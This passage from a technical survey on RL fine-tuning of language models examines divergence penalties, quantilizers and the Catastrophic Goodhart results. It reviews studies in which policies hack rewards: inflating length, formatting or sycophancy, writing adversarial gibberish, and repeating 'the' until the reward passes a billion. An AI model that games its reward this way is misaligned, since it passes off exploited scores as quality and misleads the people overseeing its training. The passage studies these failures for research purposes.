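The evidence about rare tokens is also less direct than the example suggests. When Qi and colleagues removed clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit, which blocks the rise from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, kept the outputs varied but did not significantly improve efficiency. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the outputs later lost their variety and performance dropped. The model did best with both limits removed, so letting rare tokens rise explains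 only part of the benefit.

DPPO lets such tokens rise much faster than clipping does. With a threshold of 0.15, a token can rise from 10⁻⁵ to about 0.15 in one batch before the limit stops it. If a single early token determines the plan, a plan that starts at 1 per cent could take over in about seven batches, compared with about 26 under clipping.

### Squaring the mass or squaring the ratio

DPPO ignores a token that has crossed the threshold and does nothing to bring it back. Yao and colleagues replace this cut-off with a smooth penalty in a method called DRPO. For each sampled token, DRPO maximizes

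rA − (|A|/2δ) μ(r − 1)²,

where δ now stands for the threshold. As a token's probability moves away from μ, the penalty gradually weakens the update. It cancels the update when |π − μ| reaches δ and reverses it beyond that.

An earlier method, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), has the same form without the factor μ, so it penalizes a given change in probability more heavily for rarer tokens. Averaged over samples from μ, and leaving the advantages aside, SPO's penalty is proportional to Σ(π − μ)²/μ, the chi-squared form, while DRPO's is proportional to Σ(π − μ)². Increasing a token's probability by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to DRPO's sum whatever the token, but adds 0.0002 to SPO's sum if the token started at 0.5 and 10 if it started at 10⁻⁵.

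The plain sum of squares failed the merging test in the discussion of Chentsov's theorem. If a tokenizer splits one word into two equally likely variants, DRPO's penalty on the same change in behaviour falls by half. Yao and colleagues accept that their penalty isn't a true divergence, but argue that well-behaved gradients matter more. Rare tokens appear constantly in sampled text, and under SPO a few of them can dominate an update.

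In six training set-ups, with models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, DRPO matched or beat the best of the other methods. SPO and ratio clipping were often unstable, especially with low-precision arithmetic. Training with no limit did well in some set-ups but deteriorated in three of the six, and in one of those accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. KL and total-variation penalties, also measured from the sampling policy, did worse than DRPO, and tuning the KL penalty in one set-up didn't bring it level with DRPO.

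Yao and colleagues, however, report a threshold of 12.5 for both DRPO and SPO, which is hard to reconcile with DRPO's results. A probability can't change by more than 1, so by the published formula DRPO's penalty could weaken an update by at most 8 per cent and never reverse it. Such a weak penalty could hardly explain why DRPO stayed stable where unlimited training deteriorated, so the training code may scale the threshold differently. If it doesn't, the experiment compared a chi-squared penalty that can be triggered by rare tokens, whose ratios can easily exceed 13.5, with a squared-mass penalty that has almost no effect. Either way, the evidence that chi-squared penalties on single tokens can destabilize training is stronger than the evidence that squared mass is the right replacement.

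### Limits that depend on position

All these methods apply the same limit to every token, although a change near the start of a response affects everything after it. The classical bound on the error in PPO's estimate grows with the square of the response length, and Li and colleagues show that it quickly becomes too loose to be useful. For 4,096 tokens with a KL of at most 0.0001 each, the bound is 1,677, even though the largest possible reward is 1. Their own bounds are much tighter, but the best of them is still 8.2 even if the KL for the whole response is only 0.01. Their method discards a whole response if any token's divergence is too large.

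*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes a finer rule, CPPO. It starts with DPPO's threshold for the first token and raises it steadily to a limit 25 per cent higher for the last. CPPO also tightens the limit for the next token once the weighted average divergence over the text so far exceeds a set level. For one of the models, this level was 0.015, a tenth of the limit for a single token, so a response can contain a few large changes but not a long run of them.

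The paper compares the methods on problems from three years of a mathematics competition. These are average accuracies in per cent, each from the best checkpoint within the same training period:

| Model | Ratio clipping (GRPO) | DPPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, already post-trained | 27.91 | 28.19 | 31.88 |
| 1.7B base | 8.89 | 10.90 | 12.78 |
| 8B base | 23.96 | 28.89 | 31.11 |
| 30B base | 38.19 | 49.23 | 54.79 |

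Discarding whole responses based on their worst token reached only 20.27 with the 30-billion-parameter model. On the post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, randomly reassigning CPPO's limits to different positions made the results worse, so the order of the limits matters, not just their variation. This fits with Meng and colleagues' finding that training changes the start of a response most. Xiangxin Zhou co-wrote the DPPO, DRPO and CPPO papers, so they don't independently confirm one another.

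CPPO's budget comes closer than the other limits to treating a response as a whole, but it too starts again with each batch.

### Learned rewards

Nearly all of these experiments used a program to check the answers to mathematics problems. A rare continuation that gets a high score from such a program has usually led to a correct answer, so a method that lets its probability rise quickly will tend to look better. With a learned reward model, the same high score may be an error. These limits, like the reference penalty, apply whether or not the score is right, so we can't infer from faster learning on mathematics which method would do better with a learned reward model.

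In one of their experiments with a learned reward model, Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers.

| | Reward, step 150 | Reward, step 450 | AlpacaEval win rate, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping (GRPO) | 36.70 | 45.24 | 77.05 |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 70.27 | 80.90 |

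The win rates are adjusted for length, and the untrained model's was 59.39. Qi and colleagues report the benchmark at step 150 because later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower benchmark scores, which they take as a sign of reward hacking. This is overoptimization in the sense used here, and it happened even though DPPO limited every update.

These runs don't show whether limiting mass makes the problem worse than limiting ratios. DPPO raised the reward faster, so it could also reach the reward model's errors sooner. But its reward at step 150 was already higher than GRPO's at step 450. If GRPO's later checkpoints also lost quality, DPPO had both the higher reward and the better answers at step 150, which would be evidence that limiting mass is not worse. Settling the question would require comparing the quality of the two policies at equal reward or at equal divergence from the reference,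 and Qi and colleagues report neither comparison.

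## Which reward errors a divergence limit contains

The earlier calculations fixed a reward error and found the best policy under a given penalty. We can instead limit the divergence from the reference to at most D and bound how much any policy within that limit can raise the average reward error. The bound holds for whichever of these policies training finds, but it requires a different assumption about the errors for each type of divergence.

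Let ē be the average error under the reference policy, so that the rise is E_π[e] − ē.

### One bound for each penalty

The earlier covariance bound on the gain in score, an instance of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, also applies to errors. Under a chi-squared limit, the average error rises by at most σ√(2D), where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the reference. This bound holds for changes of any size and requires only that the error have finite variance. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2020) derives this inequality, known as the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound, from a general theory of how far an average can move under a limit on an f-divergence.

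For reverse KL, take any λ > 0 and compare π with the policy proportional to π₀ exp(λe). The KL divergence between those two policies can't be negative, and writing it out gives

E_π[e] − ē ≤ (D + log E_π₀[exp(λ(e − ē))])/λ.

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula. It gives a finite bound only if the exponential average is finite for some λ, so large errors must be at least exponentially rare. An error is *sub-Gaussian* if its exponential average is no larger than that of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. The logarithm of the average is then at most λ²σ²/2, and the bound is smallest at λ = √(2D)/σ, where it is again σ√(2D).

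Under a total variation limit of D, a policy can move up to D of its probability from the output with the lowest reward error to the output with the highest. If those errors differ by B, the average error rises by at most BD. If errors have no upper limit, the average error can rise without limit.

Forward KL has the same weakness, because its penalty for making a rare output more common barely depends on how rare the output was. A limit of 0.01 therefore lets a policy produce any one output in about 1 per cent of its responses. If the reward errors span a range of at most B, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average error to B√(D/2), where D is the divergence.

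A cap on the ratio of policy to reference probability requires the weakest assumption about reward errors, which is that their average under the reference is finite. If no ratio may exceed M, the worst policy samples only from the most overrated 1/M of the reference's probability mass. Its average error is the average within that fraction, which is then also finite.

| Limit | Largest rise in average error | Property the error needs |
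|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty at most D | σ√(2D) | finite variance |
| Reverse KL at most D | σ√(2D) if sub-Gaussian | exponentially thin upper tail |
| Forward KL at most D | B√(D/2) | bounded |
| Total variation at most D | BD | bounded |
| Every ratio at most M | average of the worst 1/M, minus ē | finite mean |

The Rényi divergences connect three of these rows. For order α > 1, Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a bound if the average of |e|^(α/(α − 1)) is finite. The exponent is 2 at α = 2 (chi-squared) and falls to 1 as α goes to infinity, where the Rényi divergence limits the largest ratio. It grows without limit as α approaches 1 (reverse KL). In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption about the reward when they solve for the best policy under a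 Rényi limit.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decision rule that limits the largest ratio of an output's new probability to its probability under the reference policy. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability mass, and samples from it in the reference's proportions. Each output it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference, apart from ties at the boundary.

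According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that from the reference, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. This holds for any harm that the score leaves out, as long as the harm is never negative, and the developer doesn't need to know which outputs cause it. No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. The guarantee for a q-quantilizer has to hold even when a single output causes all the harm, so the rule can make no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. The expected score is highest when the rule gives the top-ranked outputs that full increase until the probabilities add up to 1.

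*Best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest score, has a similar guarantee. It can only return a response it has drawn, so the probability of returning any given response is at most n times its probability under the reference. Best-of-100 therefore has the same guarantee as a 0.01-quantilizer.

MIRI lists several weaknesses of quantilizers. Their guarantee depends on the reference distribution, and it means little if ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results. Quantilizers also do badly in repeated decisions because the probability ratios multiply from one decision to the next. Ten separate choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as under the reference. To keep the factor at 10, the quantilizer would have to rank whole sequences.

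### Small changes and well-behaved errors

When errors are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ equal to their standard deviation, as normally distributed errors are, the chi-squared and reverse-KL bounds have the same formula. This also holds approximately for small changes when other errors have exponentially thin tails, because the logarithm in the Donsker–Varadhan bound is close to λ²σ²/2 when λ is small. The first correction to the bound adds σD times one third of the error's skewness.

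Exponentially distributed errors only just meet the reverse-KL condition. If their standard deviation is 1, the largest possible rise r satisfies D = r − log(1 + r). The table compares them with normal errors of the same standard deviation.

| D | Reverse KL, normal errors | Reverse KL, exponential errors | Chi-squared bound for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
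| 5 | 3.16 | 7.09 | 3.16 |

Once changes are large, the same value of D gives a policy different amounts of freedom under different divergences. Reverse KL never exceeds the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of one plus twice the chi-squared penalty. A chi-squared penalty of 5 therefore limits reverse KL to at most log 11, or about 2.4 nats.

The small-change results require every ratio to stay close to 1, which a small KL doesn't guarantee. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn high reward by raising a few ratios enormously while its KL stays small.

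### How heavy tails defeat a KL limit

Suppose that errors above x have reference probability x⁻ᵃ, with a > 1 so that the average error is finite. Now raise the total probability of those outputs to x^(−1/2), keep their relative proportions, and scale everything else down to make room. The outputs contribute more than x · x^(−1/2) = √x to the average error. By the earlier formula for raising a rare output, the reverse KL is about

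x^(−1/2)((a − ½) log x − 1).

The square root grows faster than the logarithm, so as x increases, the KL tends to zero while the average error grows without limit. The table uses a = 3 and errors of at least 1, which have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75 under the reference.

| Errors targeted | New probability | Rise in average error | Reverse KL | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
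| above 100 | 0.1 | 15 | 1.06 | 5,000 |
| above 10,000 | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| above 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| above 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.0045 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

In the last row, 9,999 responses in 10,000 come from the unexploited part of the reference distribution.

Exponential tails are the dividing line because of how the KL per unit of error changes as errors grow. If errors above x have reference probability p, giving them a small mass ε adds about εx to the average error and at most about ε log(1/p) to the KL. Each unit of average error therefore adds roughly log(1/p)/x nats. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, this ratio is about x/2, so larger errors add more KL per unit. For exponential errors it stays at 1. For the power law it is a(log x)/x, which falls toward zero.

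Raising β doesn't help, because the penalized objective has no maximum at any β. Each unit of error adds 1 to the score and subtracts β times the KL divergence it requires, and that divergence falls below 1/β once x is large enough.

The same problem arises in statistics. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) explains that the standard KL duality is not useful for bounding averages that depend mainly on rare events, so it uses Rényi divergences instead.

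### The same construction under chi-squared

With a chi-squared limit of D, the policy can give errors above x a probability of at most about √(2D) · x^(−a/2). These errors add roughly √(2D) · x^(1−a/2) to the average error, up to a constant factor. If a is greater than 2, this contribution shrinks as x increases. For example, with a = 3 and D = 0.5, errors above 10,000 can receive a probability of one in a million, which adds 0.015 to the average. If a is less than 2, the contribution grows without limit as x increases, so the chi-squared penalty also fails to contain these errors.

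At a = 2, the contribution is the same at every threshold, so the damage from this construction is bounded. But the variance is infinite, and a policy that spreads its extra probability over many sizes of error can still raise the average without limit, so the chi-squared guarantee needs a > 2. The average grows very slowly, and extending the range the policy exploits from a million to a trillion increases the damage by less than half.

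Many heavy-tailed error distributions have finite variance, including the lognormal and those whose tails fall like exp(−√x). A chi-squared limit contains both of these kinds of error, but a KL limit contains neither.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the KL failure in general and apply the result to language models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the paper, the score is the true value V plus an error, and a distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(sx), goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0.

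Their first theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. The proof gives values above x a total probability of c/x, which raises the mean by about c or more. The constant c can be arbitrarily large. As x grows, the KL divergence still tends to zero, because a heavy tail makes log(1/p) grow more slowly than x, where p is the original probability of a value above x. A second theorem shows that with a light tail, a small KL divergence permits only a small change in the mean.

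A third theorem extends the result from score distributions to language models. Text generation has no randomness beyond the choice of tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. A developer could therefore compute the next-token probabilities that produce the desired distribution over whole responses. The construction multiplies the probability of every response above the threshold by the same factor, so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between the score distributions.

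Together, these theorems imply that if the score is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies with almost no KL have an enormous average score but no more true value than the reference. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization fails, not necessarily that quality falls. By the second theorem, a light-tailed true value can't fall far when the KL is small. True value could fall without limit only if it had a heavy lower tail of its own, for example if a few very rare outputs were extremely harmful.

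A more encouraging theorem assumes that true value V and error e are independent and light-tailed, and that V has no upper limit. The average true value of the best KL-penalized policy then grows without limit as the penalty weight β falls to zero. The best policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp((V + e)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(e/β). True value and error therefore remain independent after the reweighting, and true value rises as if there were no error. The tails must be thinner than every exponential for this argument to work at every β. With exponential errors of standard deviation 1, there is no best policy once β is 1 or less.

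The last two theorems replace the penalty with a score threshold. The policy samples from the reference and keeps only responses that meet the threshold, which makes it a quantilizer whose fraction q shrinks as the threshold rises. If errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value of the selected responses returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises. That average instead grows without limit if the errors' tails are thinner than every exponential and true value is unbounded. A ratio cap keeps the average error finite at each q, but heavy tails can still remove all the benefit of selecting more strictly.

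Kwa and colleagues simulated this with best-of-n sampling for n up to 65,536. They drew true value and error independently. When the error's variance was finite, they gave true value twice the error's standard deviation. With normal errors, true value rose steadily with n. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it usually rose at first and began to decline between n = 100 and n = 1,000.

Light-tailed error is not enough to ensure that stricter selection keeps improving quality if the error depends on true value, V. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of V. Responses that score above 10 almost always do so because of error, since V exceeds 10 only about once in 10²³ samples. As the threshold rises, the average true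 value of the responses above it approaches 1, because responses with V near 1 need the least error to reach the threshold. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but stricter selection stops improving quality in either case.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia, and Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

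The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, but were still consistent with a light tail. Llama's text is the better test because a developer would train a chat model, not a generator of random tokens. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the rewards are consistent with light-tailed errors, since a heavy-tailed error would normally give the scores a heavy tail too.

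Samples of this size provide little evidence about very rare errors. If one response in a million had an enormous error, 16,000 samples would include no such response about 98 per cent of the time.

To look further into the tail, they used a search method called Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which changes tokens step by step to raise the score. After 1,000 steps, the best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text in 1 per cent of its responses would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward, or about 520 nats per unit of reward. A policy could gain far more at the same KL by favouring Llama's own high-scoring responses. But the search was designed to raise the score, not to keep the text probable, so it could easily have missed a fluent response with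 a smaller error that would add much less KL.

### Bounded scores

A language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so the reward errors on those texts have a maximum and their distribution can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

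Any error with range B is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2, so under a reverse KL limit the average error rises by at most B√(KL/2). This guarantee can be weak when the range is much larger than the typical error. Suppose the reward model overrates output D, which has a reference probability of one in a million, by 100 and scores everything else correctly. Raising D's probability to one in a hundred increases the average error by about 1.

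The error's standard deviation under the reference is only 0.1, and the reverse KL for this change is 0.082. Using these values in σ√(2D) would give an upper bound of 0.04 on the rise, 25 times smaller than the actual rise of 1. The valid bound uses σ = 50 and gives 20. The chi-squared penalty is 50, and its bound gives the correct value of 1.

Clipping the reward reduces B directly, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But clipping can introduce other errors if true value is heavy-tailed. They give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses if its reward were clipped.

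### Whether training finds these policies

The theorems establish that bad policies exist within a KL limit, but not that training reaches them. Under the power law with a = 3, errors above 10,000 have a reference probability of one in a trillion. A million samples from the reference would typically include nothing much above 100, which corresponds to the first row of the earlier table, with a KL of 1.06. To reach the rows with larger errors, training would need either far more samples or a pattern that lets it move gradually from small errors to large ones.

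Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted β to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later, its responses contained a very large number of them, and the reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on the training settings and that reward clipping would have prevented it.

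They also doubt that ordinary training with a fixed β would end at the policies in their proof. They think the score and the KL would more likely both grow, and true value might grow with them. They think the failure is more likely when a developer holds KL at a target. Once training has found an exploitable error, enlarging it raises the reward more than any improvement in quality could. The highest reward then comes from using most of the limited KL to produce the error, which leaves little for better answers.

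Zhang and colleagues tested whether a Rényi penalty works better than a KL penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores from a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. Because the scores of open reward models often appear light-tailed on familiar prompts, they created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept climbing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off.

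In a second experiment, the heavy tails came from the reward model's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They passed the reward model raw token numbers without the prompt, which let nonsensical text score highly. Reward again rose in the KL run while scores from a separate reward model eventually fell, a decline that did not occur in the runs with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

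All of these runs used β = 1. At the same β, a Rényi penalty of order α is α times as strong as reverse KL for small changes, and for orders above 1 it is at least as strong for every change. The Rényi runs may therefore have done better because their penalty was stronger, and a KL run with a larger β might also have stopped before the collapse.

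## Where reward models are wrong

Every bound on a divergence limit assumes something about how reward errors are distributed over the reference policy's outputs. Whether a penalty restrains the harmful errors therefore depends on which outputs have them. Researchers have studied errors in three kinds of output: those the reference policy rarely produces, common ones that share a feature such as length, and the highest-scoring ones, where the reward model may not be able to tell very good from best. These groups overlap, since a badly overrated rare output is also one of the highest-scoring.

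Reward models also make many mistakes on familiar text, so rare outputs can't account for all their errors. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured an accuracy of 72.3 per cent on prompts and responses like those in the training data. The reward model therefore ranked more than one pair in four differently from the recorded preference, although some of those preferences were probably wrong.

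### Overoptimization curves

Much of the evidence comes from an experimental design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements throughout training is expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled comparisons, smaller proxy models learned from those labels, and policies were trained on the proxies' scores. The gold model then scored the policies' outputs, which showed when the proxy score had stopped reflecting quality.

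With d = √KL(π‖π₀), they fitted these curves to the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the size of the proxy model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at log d = a/b − 1 for reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty didn't measurably raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL, and its effect was much like that of stopping training earlier.

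These curves show how far a policy can move before quality falls, but not which outputs cause the fall. They also measure errors only against the gold model, so if the gold and proxy models both overrate long answers, a policy that exploits this appears to improve.

Later work casts doubt on √KL as a universal measure of the danger. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports higher gold scores at the same KL from retraining the reward model, without new human labels, and moving the reference policy partway through training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold ratings against KL for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with reward models of five sizes. KL sometimes fell from one checkpoint to the next, and the paper doesn't treat its KL values as a validated budget.

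### Outputs the reference rarely produces

The preference data for a reward model usually come from the reference policy or a similar model, so they contain few examples of anything the reference rarely does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) described this problem and gave an Atari example in which a new agent trained from scratch on a frozen, fully trained reward model. The agent's return according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply.

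*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error using the reward model's squared error on its own training distribution and a coefficient that grows as the policy moves into regions where that distribution has little data. The earlier chi-squared bound, σ√(2D), also multiplies an error measured under the reference by a measure of how far the policy has moved. Both are upper limits, and the actual error may be far below them if the reward model generalizes well.

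Ackermann and colleagues add that more data from the reference policy may not solve the problem. If the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly, it has to make errors somewhere. Training it on reference outputs gives the best approximation for those outputs, but generally not for the trained policy's outputs. They show this in a toy task with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked the initial policy's actions accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the true reward rose and then declined.

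Their evidence from language models is less direct. Their method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce, and then penalizes divergence from the current policy instead of the original one. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote summaries, and the gold model compared them with reference summaries. Each result comes from one random seed.

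| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO, with its value function reset | 60.0 |
| PPO, with the reference moved | 67.5 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7 |

Moving the reference while keeping the old reward model accounts for most of the gain over PPO. The reweighting was also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep the estimates stable, which turns a ratio of 10⁻²⁰ into about 0.95. The retrained reward model therefore learned from almost the same data as before, and the extra gain from retraining may come partly from the new model having different random errors. These results don't show how much accuracy the original reward model had lost.

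A reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark isn't a reliable measure of its accuracy during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training uses the reward model only on the current policy's outputs, which can differ substantially from those in a benchmark.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured reward accuracy on the policy's own outputs and found no deterioration. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained for 100 steps on a judge's estimates of whether its answers were correct, and the researchers checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. So a policy can change without finding outputs that the judge overrates, at least in a short run on questions with definite answers. The run may have been a weak test, because in 57 per cent of the groups of eight answers,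 the answers were all right or all wrong, and such groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

### Searching for high-scoring bad outputs

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, deliberately searched for overrated outputs. They started with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter chat model and trained it as an adversary to write responses that one reward model, the target, scored highly and another scored very low. If a response scored above the original chat model's average on the target, the adversary's reward was the target's score minus several times the other model's score.

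The attacks targeted three leading open reward models, and four human annotators judged 50 pairs for each method. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the annotators disagreed with the reward model's preference, both for the adversary and for a policy simply trained on the same reward for three times the optimal duration.

| Reward model | Adversary | Ordinary overtraining |
|---|---|---|
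| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | 100 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79 | 18 |

The reward models made different errors. The first gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't transfer to the other.

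Even large reward models therefore make severe errors on some strange outputs. But the search selected outputs for being overrated, so its success rates don't measure how common such outputs are. Bukharin and colleagues also define an unusual output by how much two reward models disagree about it, not by its probability under the reference. Text without punctuation is almost certainly rare in a chat model's responses, but the paper doesn't plot errors against rarity.

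They then added about 1,000 of these examples to the reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as preferred. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained with the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary reward models. But in their experiments with a gold model, the best score a policy reached rose only slightly. This suggests that errors on strange outputs matter more when training goes on too long than when it stops near the policy's best score.

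The chi-squared penalty charges most for exploiting an error on one very rare output, as in the earlier move from A to D.

### Common outputs that share a feature

Bukharin and colleagues found that after ordinary overtraining, the policy often still wrote high-quality responses with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting, and usually did not produce gibberish. Formatting is common in a chat model's responses, so the policy can use more of it without discovering anything rare.

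Length is the best-known example of such a feature. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer responses accounted for most of the reward gained in several training runs, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Agreement with the user is another example. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that endorses the user's mistake to a correct one. If labelers share the bias, collecting more of their comparisons won't remove it.

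A small bias in the reward model can greatly change how often a common feature appears. Suppose the reference uses bullet points in 30 per cent of responses and the reward model overrates every such response by the same amount. Under reverse KL, the bias multiplies the odds of using bullet points by exp(bias/β). Raising their share to 60 per cent means multiplying the odds by 3.5, which takes a bias of 0.063 when β = 0.05. At the same β, the reward model would have to overrate output D, which has a reference probability of one in a million, by 0.69 for it to receive half the policy's probability.

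A small reward for length has a similar effect. If the score rises by 0.05 for each standard deviation of length, the best policy under the same penalty shifts the average length by 0.05/β, or one standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, length would explain 0.25 per cent of their variance under the reference, which a developer could easily overlook. By the earlier formula s²/2, the shift has a KL of 0.5 nats.

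When a policy exploits a common feature, the divergences give similar penalties. For the rise in bullet points from 30 to 60 per cent, the penalty is 0.18 under forward KL, 0.19 under reverse KL, 0.21 under chi-squared and 0.30 under total variation. For a length shift of one standard deviation, chi-squared gives the largest penalty. At β = 0.05, none of the smooth penalties is large enough to stop a bias of this size.

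### The highest-scoring outputs

As β falls, training concentrates the policy on the outputs the reward model scores highest, so it should matter more that the reward model ranks those outputs correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for reverse KL in *Chasing the Tail*. They assume that the true rewards of the reference policy's outputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the reward model's scores have the same distribution but may put the outputs in the wrong order.

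Since the best policy reweights outputs by exp(score/β) and the distribution of scores is always the same, the KL depends only on β and not on which outputs the reward model has misplaced. Let g(u) be the true reward of an output with score u. The policy's average true reward is

∫₀¹ g(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1)).

This is also the policy's probability of beating a random reference output. The exponential gives the top scores most of the weight. At β = 0.2, the top tenth of scores gets 40 per cent of the weight and the bottom tenth gets 0.4 per cent.

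The table evaluates the formula for reward models that reverse the order of the outputs within one region and rank the others correctly.

| β | KL | No errors | Top tenth reversed | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Reversing the bottom half makes almost no difference once the KL is moderate. With the top half reversed, quality rises and then falls, the pattern that Gao and colleagues observed. KL is the same across each row, so it can't by itself predict when quality will fall.

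*Chasing the Tail* describes a collapse in win rate when the errors are at the top, but how far the win rate falls depends on how many outputs the reward model puts out of order. If the model reverses only the top tenth, the policy ends up choosing an output better than 90 per cent of the reference's, and the win rate never falls below 0.9 once it has passed that level. It falls severely only if poor outputs receive top scores. A worthless output with a score near 1 counts as an error at the top, because the weight in the formula depends on the score, not on the true reward. The strange responses that Bukharin and colleagues found would be errors of this kind.

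The theorem also assumes that two outputs of equal quality get equal scores, so it doesn't cover reward models that favor length or formatting regardless of quality.

### Telling very good from best

In their experiments, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used *rubrics*, lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, instead of a learned reward model. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, a smaller model checked each response against them, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the response met. To make the rubrics better at telling strong responses apart, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two such responses and asked it to add criteria that distinguished them.

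The rubrics were tested on 1,000 prompts by comparing the preferences they produced with GPT-4.1's own. The stronger pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the weaker pairs from its base model. The last column of the table gives the base model's win rate against Qwen3-8B after training on medical prompts. All figures are percentages.

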